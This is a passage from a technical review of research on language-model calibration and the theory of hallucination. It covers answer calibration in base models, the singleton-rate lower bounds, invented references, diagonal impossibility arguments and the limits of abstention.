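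The main theorem generalises this calculation. It covers any rule that sorts texts into answers, and every adjustment that raises or lowers the probability of the model's most likely answer by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in it. The model is perfectly calibrated in its most likely answers if and only if none of these adjustments would lower its loss on the same questions. Nakkiran and colleagues call the second condition local loss optimality. They prove the equivalence in full, along with a version for models that are only nearly calibrated. Local loss optimality is a modest requirement, because even an inaccurate model can meet it if rescaling its confidence alone would not lower its loss.

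Showing that real base models are locally optimal requires two steps beyond the theorem, and both are still partly conjecture. One is the assumption that pre-training leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Błasiok and colleagues proposed this earlier and proved a weaker statement that supports it. The assumption also fits how language-model developers work, since they watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care mainly about accuracy, and their networks are sometimes severely overconfident.

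The argument also requires that the adjustment be easy for the model to learn. This isn't obvious, because the adjustment applies to whole answers while the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" a less likely answer, the model must change the probabilities of several possible first words, including "Paris", "It's" and "The". It can only do that correctly if it can already estimate how likely each opening is to lead to the answer "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates at every point in its answer would need only a small additional circuit to make the adjustment. Their proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will produce it.

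The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can tell, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to produce the model's final answers to GSM8K problems directly from the question. As with P(IK), the training data came from the model's own samples, but the target was what the model would answer instead of whether it would be right. The better a model could learn to predict its own answers, the better calibrated it tended to be. This supports the theory, though the evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset.

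The argument for calibration covers only a model's confidence in the answer it gives the highest probability. Matching the probabilities of all possible answers at once would require far too many adjustments for a model to learn. The argument also depends on the cross-entropy loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Calibration is expected when a model can predict its answer before it starts, which it usually cannot do if it has to work through a hard problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on maths problems when they answered at once, but underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, even when it was only slightly more common than the others. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the correct answer and the other 20 go wrong in different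 ways, the measured confidence is 60 per cent, although the most common answer is nearly certain to be right. Someone who reads just one attempt, however, has a 60 per cent chance of seeing the correct answer.

*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found the opposite problem, overconfidence. When LLaMA base models wrote an explanation before answering, they gave many of their wrong answers with high confidence. Given eight worked examples, the 30-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.289 on a test of common sense. The study measured confidence as the probability of the answer token after the explanation, when the text may already have committed the model to an answer. Sampling many attempts also captures the chance that the model would have reasoned differently.

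*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two probabilities for models that state their confidence. Before reasoning, it is the probability that the model will solve the problem, P(correct | question). After reasoning, it is the probability that the particular answer is right, P(correct | question, reasoning, answer). A model can estimate one of these accurately and the other poorly, so anyone describing a reasoning model's calibration has to specify which one they mean.

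### Prompts and unfamiliar questions

All the base-model results from Nakkiran and colleagues used prompts with five worked examples, and the number of examples can greatly affect calibration. In the 2023 experiments, LLaMA-30B classified film reviews as positive or negative with 61 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 0.083 when it had no examples. One example raised accuracy to 93 per cent but also raised ECE to 0.163. With eight examples, accuracy was 96 per cent and ECE fell to 0.080. But on a small test of whether one statement follows from another, ECE rose from 0.069 with no examples to 0.312 with one, and was still 0.181 with eight.

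Calibration depends on the prompt as well as the model, and the examples in the prompt also have to differ from one another. On the film reviews, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.064 with eight different examples. When the prompt repeated a single example, ECE rose to 0.219 in the worse of two versions, and accuracy fell from 95 to 61 per cent.

The theory also requires questions that resemble the training text, since the loss compares the model's answers with what people wrote. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but they would expect base models to be miscalibrated on it. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA with their large models, but those models chose from a visible list of options, so the result may not carry over to free answers. They also warned that their analysis could not separate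 the truth from what humans say.

More recent evidence on free-form answers is mixed. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *BaseCal* that the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 base models are better calibrated on TriviaQA than their post-trained versions. They then used each base model to score its post-trained counterpart's answers, using the average token probability as the confidence. ECE was between 0.03 and 0.11 on TriviaQA, but between 0.16 and 0.32 on three other question sets. ECE also fell with model size, from 0.112 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.044 for the 72-billion-parameter one, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found no benefit from size.

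The base model is judging another model's text here, so this is not a direct contradiction. The measure can also overstate the model's confidence because it averages token probabilities. If a name takes four tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 0.85, although the model gave the whole name a probability of only 0.4. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a base model's token probabilities are reliable on every set of questions.

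Pre-trained (base) models' confidence scores are a worse guide to long reasoning. For five Qwen3 reasoning models, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared confidence scores from the matching base models with agreement among the reasoning model's own samples. The base-model scores did worse for every model and on every dataset, probably because long chains of reasoning look unlike the text on which the base model was calibrated, and because the reasoning model can solve problems that the base model cannot.

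### Long answers

There is much less evidence on long factual answers. Researchers can extract and compare the single answer in a one-sentence reply to a trivia question. A biography may contain thirty claims, some true and some false, and two samples can agree on most of them and differ on the rest. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring calibration claim by claim for such answers, but note that checking individual claims can introduce errors. Tan and colleagues did not test long answers, and the longest factual answers in the Apple experiments were single sentences. The good results for base models have therefore not yet been shown to hold for long answers, where readers would find errors hardest to spot.

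### Confidence in words

A base model's answer probabilities can be well calibrated even when the confidence it states is not. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured both in three base models on multiple-choice tests. They first took the probability of the chosen answer relative to the other options, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. Each cell below gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the answer probabilities, followed by the ECE for the stated confidence.

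| Base model | School science | Academic subjects (MMLU) | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 / 0.353 | 0.044 / 0.408 | 0.016 / 0.591 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.084 / 0.108 | 0.012 / 0.366 | 0.051 / 0.249 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.080 / 0.330 | 0.005 / 0.166 | 0.077 / 0.240 |

The stated confidence was worse in all nine cases, usually by a wide margin. Qwen was underconfident on the common-sense questions, stating an average confidence of 27 per cent but getting 85 per cent right. Mistral was overconfident on MMLU, stating 85 per cent but getting 60 per cent right. A single correction for all base models would therefore make some of them worse.

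The theory gives no reason to expect a base model's stated confidence to be well calibrated. It concerns the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues explicitly exclude stated confidence from their study. When a prompt asks for a percentage, a base model produces a number that would be plausible in such a text. Little in its training text could have taught it how often its own answers are right.

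*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 30 base and post-trained models. On its eight classification tasks, the correlation between a base model's stated confidence and the probability it gave its answer averaged only 0.118, where 1 would be perfect. Larger base models tended to do better. Small ones often gave their confidence as 8 or 10 out of 10 whatever the question, so their ratings did little to distinguish reliable answers from doubtful ones. Changing the prompt mostly raised or lowered stated confidence, and putting criticism or approval before the question raised it without bringing it closer to the model's internal probabilities.

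## Whether a calibrated pre-trained model has to hallucinate

In 2024, Kalai and Vempala derived a minimum rate of hallucination from the observations that pre-training pushes a base model to match its training text and that much of what people write cannot be worked out from anything else they have written. Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer without having read them. One of their examples is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody has written it down before, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors on facts like that.

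The argument starts from ideal training text, in which every statement is true, each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and the documents are independent draws from a source that never changes. Even this text will not contain every fact the source could produce. Suppose that the model has never seen 20 per cent of the facts in new documents. A model with distribution calibration produces each kind of content about as often as the source does, so about 20 per cent of its own statements must also be ones it has not seen.

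Nearly all of the unseen statements in the model's 20 per cent will be false if two more assumptions hold. First, false statements of the relevant kind must vastly outnumber true ones. This is plausible for lunches, since for every meal somebody ate there are countless possible meals that nobody ate. Second, the training text must give no clue about which unseen statements are true, so that the model cannot favour the true ones.

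Calibration only requires probabilities to match on average within groups of equally probable statements. This leaves a possible loophole, in which a model moves probability from unseen facts to familiar ones by putting them in the same group. Kalai and Vempala prove that this gains almost nothing, because the model cannot identify which unseen statements are facts, and unseen statements greatly outnumber seen ones.

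Nobody can directly observe how many facts are missing from a text, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of examples, called the singleton rate or monofact rate. It works because the order of the examples is arbitrary. If we drew one more example than the training set holds, the chance that the last one is new would equal the chance that any given one has no duplicate, which is the expected share of singletons.

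The simplest version of the theorem holds with probability at least 99 per cent:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration is how much probability would have to move to make the model calibrated. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The bound cannot be made much stronger. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorises every fact it has seen and produces random unseen statements at the singleton rate. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate. More training text may not lower the hallucination rate much, because in many collections the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows.

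In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same assumptions about facts, nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods, whether or not the model is calibrated. Calibration matters because it forces the model to make unseen statements. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't help if the model still makes them. Within this framework, a model can avoid error only by repeating its training data or by stating no facts.

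### Telling valid text from errors

The *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues generalises the result to any kind of error, and adds prompts and abstentions. It does so by comparing text generation with the easier task of deciding whether a given text is valid.

The "is it valid?" task is to label each text as valid or not. Half of the examples are genuine texts from the training distribution, which are all assumed to be valid. The other half are errors, drawn so that every possible error is equally likely. Any language model can do this task with a simple rule, which labels a text x as valid when the model's probability for it, p̂(x), is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. This threshold is a natural choice because 1/|E| is the probability of drawing any particular error from the error half.

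Let err be the share of the model's own output that is false, err_iiv the share of texts it mislabels in the task, and V the set of valid texts. Theorem 1 is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the weak measure of miscalibration defined earlier, the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text above it.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the only mislabelled texts are errors. Each adds 1/(2|E|) to the mislabelling rate, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate.

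Below the threshold, the only mislabelled texts are valid ones. The share of training text below the threshold is twice their contribution to the mislabelling rate. The model's own output falls below the threshold as often as training text does, give or take δ. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the cases above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

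The theorem's lower bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has no information about anyone's birthday and names each of the 365 dates equally often for each person. Every statement then has a probability just below the threshold, so the rule labels them all invalid. It classifies all the errors correctly and all the valid texts incorrectly, which makes err_iiv one half. There are 364 false statements for each true one, and δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

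Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pre-training for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect answer calibration. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text in T, the set of texts above the threshold, by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the training loss changes with s at a rate of p̂(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, some value of s would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

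This is a good reason to expect a small δ, but it is not a measurement of one. The evidence Kalai and colleagues cite from real models concerns what they call related forms of calibration, such as that of GPT-4's probabilities for the letters in a multiple-choice test. Those results are about answer calibration, and neither answer calibration nor the kind δ measures implies the other.

Theorem 2 extends the inequality to models that respond to prompts. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of false ones.

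### Birthdays that appear once

Theorem 3 applies this to arbitrary facts. Each prompt, such as a request for someone's birthday, has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers and independently of other prompts. In the training text, each prompt is followed by that answer with some probability and otherwise by an abstention, which always counts as valid.

The proof rests on an observation about timing. The model's output cannot depend on the answers to prompts it has never seen answered, so one may imagine that chance picks those answers only after training has finished. Whatever labels the model gives to the possible responses, it will then be right about half the time on average in the "is it valid?" task. Twice its mislabelling rate is therefore at least about the share of unseen facts, and the singleton rate (sr) estimates that share. With N training examples,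 the following holds with probability at least 99 per cent:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of false answers to any prompt, and the numerator is 2 because each prompt has two valid responses, the true answer and an abstention. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a 20 per cent singleton rate for birthdays and conclude that a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This bound leaves out the theorem's correction terms. For birthdays, |E| is 364, so 2/|E| is 0.0055. The sampling term is 0.118 for one million examples, from (35 + 82.9)/1,000, and 0.0146 for one hundred million, from (35 + 110.5)/10,000.

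| | One million examples | One hundred million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Correction for the number of wrong dates | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correction for sampling | −11.8 | −1.5 |
| Minimum error rate if δ = 0 | 7.7% | 18.0% |

Any miscalibration, δ, lowers the minimum in the last row by the same amount. If δ were 0.05, the minimum would be 2.7 per cent with a million examples and 13.0 per cent with a hundred million. Below about 330,000 examples, the corrections exceed the singleton rate, so the theorem gives no positive minimum. N is the number of statements about birthdays here, not words of text, so the bound is informative only for kinds of fact that appear in very large numbers.

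The large sampling correction comes from the proof technique, and a calibrated model with a million examples would not necessarily do much better than one with more. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. For other prompts it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most 21.2 per cent with a million examples and 20.1 per cent with a hundred million. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach with a hundred million examples is therefore between 18.0 and 20.1 per cent.

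The 2024 bound would be uninformative for birthdays because its correction for the ratio of facts to falsehoods would be 300/364, or 0.82, far more than a singleton rate of 0.20. It suits facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, whereas Theorem 3 also covers facts with only a few hundred.

The singleton rate indicates how many people's birthdays are missing from the training data, not which facts a model will get wrong. The model in the supplement has memorised every singleton and answers all of them correctly. Its errors are about people whose birthdays were not in its training data. The rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If ten statements give Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice and those of two private individuals once each, the singleton rate is 20 per cent, although two of the four people appear only once.

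The construction also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. Writers abstain when they lack information, so a model that copies how often they abstain has not learned to abstain when it lacks the information itself.

### Tests on small models

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship in models small enough to control how often each fact appeared in the training data. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for *PNAS*, which published it in February 2026.

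Miao and Kearns started with bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. Each training example was a row from a film database giving an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and the year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent by changing how often facts repeated. As the singleton rate rose, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

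A slope of one half is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. But it means the singleton rate alone is a poor predictor of how often a model will hallucinate. Miao and Kearns did not strictly test the inequality, and they found that the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model and the data, so their results support the direction of the relationship more than its size.

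They then miscalibrated models on purpose. Counting about 6 per cent of the examples twice halved the bigram models' hallucination rate in some cases, although the singleton rate stayed the same. The effect disappeared when they counted every example twice, because this left the proportions unchanged.

The same idea worked in some transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small models on 10,000 made-up biographies. In T5-small, with a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times during the last third of training. Hallucination in freely generated biographies fell by about 40 per cent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

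The 40 per cent figure does not hold for every model. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by only 8 to 10 per cent. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect on any of the four models. Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes a model favour facts it has learned well over uncertain ones. They warn that the model may then keep bringing up the repeated facts, which is a drawback in a model meant to write freely.

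Das and Srivastava trained bigram and longer-range models on 2,350 short customer reviews and found that hallucination closely tracked the innovation rate. But they counted a generated text as a hallucination when a judge did not accept it as a possible review. The experiment shows that new text from a weak model is often bad, but it does not show that the text is factually false.

### How far the premises hold

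Assuming error-free training data makes the model's task easier, since real training text contains many falsehoods that base models can repeat. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates without this assumption. Other simplifications could have the opposite effect. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that having several facts in one document might make real models hallucinate less than their bound implies.

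The theorem concerns facts without any pattern, but many real facts are partly predictable. A first name suggests a decade of birth, and some people have the same lunch every day. A model that picks up such patterns can guess better than chance. The theorem is also weak when there are few possible answers. With ten options, nine are wrong, and the correction of 2/9 (about 22 per cent) is larger than a singleton rate of 20 per cent.

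Theorem 3 assumes each answer can be written in only one way, as when a prompt specifies the format of a date. In its 2025 preprint of the same work, OpenAI suggests, but does not prove, that allowing several wordings would lead to even more hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem does not need this assumption, because it defines calibration over pieces of information rather than wordings.

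Theorem 1 holds however one defines the set of errors, but its usefulness depends heavily on that definition. For the model that names a random date for everyone, adding a million absurd completions per person to the set makes the "is it valid?" task easy. The task draws errors from the set with equal probability, so nearly all of them are now absurd, and the model gives those no probability. The guaranteed minimum error rate falls from 99.7 per cent to less than 0.04 per cent, but the model names wrong dates exactly as often as before, so a low bound is not evidence that a model is reliable.

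The theorems apply to a model that produces each text with exactly the probability it learned, in response to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the training text. Users may well ask about obscure people more often than writers mention them, which would raise the error rate. Developers can also change how the model picks its words, filter its output or train it further. Each of these changes produces a different distribution, which may have a much larger calibration error δ, and the theorem then allows fewer errors. This is why OpenAI's preprint describes hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. That wording is still a little strong, because a base model that fits its training text badly could also escape the bound.

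### Invented references

References to publications that do not exist are among the best-known hallucinations. Lawyers were once fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) looked for such references among 741,656 citations at six language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and found them in about 300 papers, though its method could only give a minimum.

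The singleton argument does not explain invented references well. Authors want people to find their work, so a publication usually appears on a personal page, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for publications should therefore be low. Kalai and Vempala pointed this out themselves and concluded that there is no statistical need for a base model to invent references.

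Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause, a model that is poorly suited to the task. Theorem 4 covers the simplest case, where each prompt has one correct response and abstaining is not allowed. With C options per prompt,

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest mislabelling rate that any model of the given type can achieve with any threshold. There is no calibration term. Their example is an old trigram model, which sees only the previous two words. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart. Here opt is one half and C is 2, which gives an error rate of at least 50 per cent however much text the model has read.

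For references, the limitation is probably memory. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) separate errors on facts a model never saw from errors on facts it saw but stored imperfectly. A random fact with ten possible answers takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits to store exactly, so 160 bits hold about 48 such facts. If a model must store 96 of them in 160 bits, their formula implies that it will get at least 26 per cent wrong, even though it has seen them all. They also trained Qwen3-8B on made-up random facts, holding the amount of trainable memory fixed. As the number of facts grew, the model made more errors on facts it had seen.

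Poor storage explains why a model makes errors, but not why it is confident in them. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) addresses this by treating factual recall as a membership test, in which the model must decide whether a plausible statement is one of the known facts. Guo and Li assume perfect data, a model that has seen every fact, and far more false statements than true ones. They show that when memory is limited, the best strategy under the usual logarithmic loss is to be highly confident about all the facts and equally confident about some falsehoods. Forgetting some facts, or being moderately unsure about everything, would make worse use of the memory.

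A system that accepts every true statement needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact to limit its rate of accepting false ones to ε. A rate of 1 per cent requires 6.6 bits per fact, and each halving of the rate requires one more. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books.

Evidence from generated references fits the memory explanation. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and told it to leave blank any field it was unsure about. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 were entirely invented. Accuracy rose with the number of citations a paper had, and only papers with around 1,200 citations or more were reproduced nearly word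 for word. Titles and first authors became accurate at much lower citation counts than journals and page numbers did. If citation counts roughly track how often a paper appears in the training text, seeing a reference two or three times is far from enough to reproduce it accurately. GPT-4.1 is a post-trained model, though, so its tendency to fill in doubtful fields may partly reflect later training.

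Models can also make errors when they have the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists when one detail in the description ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent, and in many cases the model that chose wrongly answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Such errors are closer to reasoning errors than to failures of memory, and counting singletons would not predict them.

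### Why a truthful model can be "poorly calibrated"

Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". They mean distribution calibration, not answer calibration, so the remark does not imply that a model has to misjudge its own reliability in order to be truthful.

Suppose people ask a base model for 1,000 birthdays. It has memorised 800 of them and never seen the other 200. Its training text always gives a date and never includes "I don't know". For the 200 unknown birthdays, the model gives each date a probability of 1 in 365 and outputs one at random. With an added rule, the model would instead answer "I don't know" whenever no date has a probability above one half.

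| | Base model | With the rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dates | about 801 | 800 |
| False dates stated as fact | about 199 | 0 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 200 |
| δ (distribution miscalibration) | 0 | 0.20 |
| ECE, treating a flat statement as 100% confidence | 0.20 | 0 |

The base model matches its training text perfectly but gives users a wrong date about a fifth of the time. With the rule, every date it gives is correct and its answer calibration is perfect. Its δ is 0.20 because a fifth of its responses are now "I don't know", which never appears in its training text. That is just enough to offset the 20 per cent of unseen facts in Theorem 3, so the theorem no longer requires any errors. The model is "poorly calibrated" here only in the sense that "I don't know" appears more often in its responses than in its training text.

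The rule needed no new knowledge, because the base model already gave the unknown dates a very low probability. The theorem therefore shows that a base model will sometimes be wrong as long as it imitates its training text, but it doesn't prevent a developer from building a model that gives a warning with every wrong answer.

It also gives no reason why answer calibration should get worse after pre-training. Kalai and Vempala reprinted a chart in which GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice test got worse after reinforcement learning, and wrote that their model suggests this change. They noted that the chart shows a different kind of calibration from the one they study. A language model can stop imitating its training text and still give each answer letter a probability that matches how often that letter is correct, so GPT-4's worse calibration needs another explanation.

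Real models are harder to fix than the one in the table, which has learned each birthday either perfectly or not at all. If Guo and Li are right about memory, a model will assign some falsehoods the same confidence as the facts it has learned, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

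## Whether every language model must hallucinate

The singleton bound applies to base models that imitate their training text, so it might not hold after later training. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim more broadly that no computable language model can be free of hallucination, however it is designed or trained. Their proof relies on diagonalisation rather than statistics. Georg Cantor used the same technique to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

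### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues define hallucination in a formal world where every finite string of symbols, s, has exactly one correct output, f(s). A language model is any program that takes a string and always finishes with an output. During training it receives pairs (s, f(s)) one at a time, so it passes through a series of states: untrained, trained on one pair, trained on two, and so on. The model hallucinates if, in every state, it gives an output other than f(s) for at least one input.

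The next step is to list the models. A computer can list all programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and according to Xu and colleagues this covers every language model proposed so far. They merge all the states of all the listed models into a single numbered list, and number the possible inputs as well. Then they construct f so that its answer to each input differs from the output of the state with the same number. With three states and three questions, it might look like this:

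| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| State 1 | no | **I don't know** | yes |
| State 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth (f) | no | yes | no |

Each entry in the last row differs from the bold entry in its column, so every state is wrong at least once, even if the table continues forever. A small change to f makes every state wrong infinitely often. Suppose f's answer to each question n differs from the outputs of states 0 through n. State 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it. A list can consist of a single model, so for any computable model there is a computable f on which it fails infinitely often.

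The argument starts with a model and then constructs a ground truth, f, that contradicts it. Since f is computable, some program answers every question in that world correctly, but that program was not on the list.

### Whether the premises fit ordinary questions

Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to real models because the formal world is part of the real one. This is the weakest step, because the theorem shows only that each model would hallucinate on some possible set of facts, not that the facts people ask about are such a set. Facts such as the capital of France do not change in response to a model's answers.

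Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, object that the definition is far too strict, which makes impossibility easy to prove. In their example, a model sees the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next digit. If either digit can come next, any prediction could be wrong. A model asked for a birthday it has never seen is in the same position, and the sensible response is to abstain.

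Under the formal definition, however, abstaining counts as failing. State 1 in the table answered "I don't know" to question 1, and the construction made "yes" the correct answer. Xu and colleagues relax this in their discussion and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions. They add that once it answers a question outside its training data, it will be wrong in some formal world. That is true, but it only means that no answer that goes beyond the evidence is guaranteed to be correct. It doesn't rule out a lookup table that abstains, or contradict OpenAI's position that models can avoid hallucination by abstaining.

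The argument applies better to some real requests. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings, and each extra letter doubles the number, so for large n no model with a polynomial time limit can finish. Another example is deciding whether one statement in first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do in every case. A model that has to answer such questions will make mistakes however much it is trained.

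Xu and colleagues also exempt models that consult databases, search engines or other outside sources, because these models learn about f from more than training pairs. Many current chatbots have such tools, so the main theorem does not cover them in ordinary use.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They prove that a single set of correct answers exists on which every computable model errs infinitely often. But they argue that this doesn't matter in practice, because infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability.

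Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all later ones wrong is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users get a wrong answer less than once per million questions they ask.

Their main theorem concerns the probability of an error on a random question S:

Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S)) < ε

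Here h(S) is the trained model's answer and F₀(S) is the set of acceptable answers. For any ε above zero, enough training data will bring the error probability below ε, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The theorem assumes that the training questions are independent draws from the same source as users' questions, and that every training answer is acceptable. It makes no assumption about grammar, meaning or whether the truth is computable. To know in advance how much data is enough, developers also need some information about how long questions tend to be.

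The proof uses a program that memorises question-and-answer pairs. If it has seen a question before, it returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns a blank. By the definition of hallucination used here, this program never hallucinates, because everything it states is an acceptable answer from its training data. Suzuki and colleagues count a blank as an error unless a blank is acceptable. The program's errors are therefore all unanswered questions, which become rarer as the training data grow.

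The amount of data required is enormous. With k symbols in the alphabet and a share r of questions longer than n characters, the sufficient number of examples is

m = (kⁿ⁺¹ / r) × ln(kⁿ⁺¹ / 2r)

where r must be less than half of ε and less than half of the accepted chance that training fails. Suppose both limits are 1 per cent, the alphabet has 27 symbols, and all but 0.4 per cent of questions have at most 20 characters. The formula then gives about 2 × 10³⁴ examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method does much better in the worst case, in which the answer to one question gives no clue to any other. They do not claim that real models need this much, since real language has patterns.

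This is a convincing reply to the diagonal argument, though it gives little indication of how quickly real error rates will fall. It also assumes that users ask the kinds of questions found in the training data. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that errors return once the future may not resemble the past. A question about yesterday's election is one example, although a model that detects that the question is new can decline to answer it.

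### What abstaining cannot cover

A model that is allowed to abstain can avoid every error by never answering, so the difficulty is how much it can answer without being wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) describes a limit that remains even when a system may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain" and only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a hallucination.

A consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others and leaves some undecided. Imamura shows that no program can always finish, output "yes" for every provable statement and output "no" for every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. The statements that received a "yes" from such a program would form a computable set containing everything provable and nothing refutable. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no such set exists.

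The obstacle is deciding when to abstain. A program can search through all possible proofs and answer when it finds a proof or a refutation. It will never be wrong, and it will eventually answer every question the theory settles. But if the theory doesn't settle a question, the program will search forever instead of abstaining.

Imamura claims no new mathematics, and notes that the obstacle disappears in simpler fields such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, because an algorithm can in principle answer every question in them correctly. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic as prone to hallucination because the time required grows doubly exponentially with the length of the question. Both are right, since an algorithm that always gives the correct answer can still take too long to be practical. Neither difficulty arises with factual questions such as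 a person's birthday or a country's capital.

### Learning to produce only valid text

Another line of theory studies whether a program can learn to produce new valid statements after seeing only valid examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set this up as a game. A "language" is an infinite set of strings, which can stand for all the true statements in one possible world. An adversary secretly picks a language from a numbered list and reveals its strings one by one, eventually showing all of them. After each example, the algorithm must name a string it has not yet seen, and it gets no feedback on whether that string is valid. It wins if, from some point on, every string it names is valid.

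In a small version adapted from an example in their paper, the strings are integers, and the language is either all integers or all integers from −n upward for some n. Suppose the adversary has shown 0, 5, −3 and 2. The language could be all integers from −3 upward, from −4 upward and so on, or all integers. An algorithm that always names a number larger than any it has seen will be right in every case.

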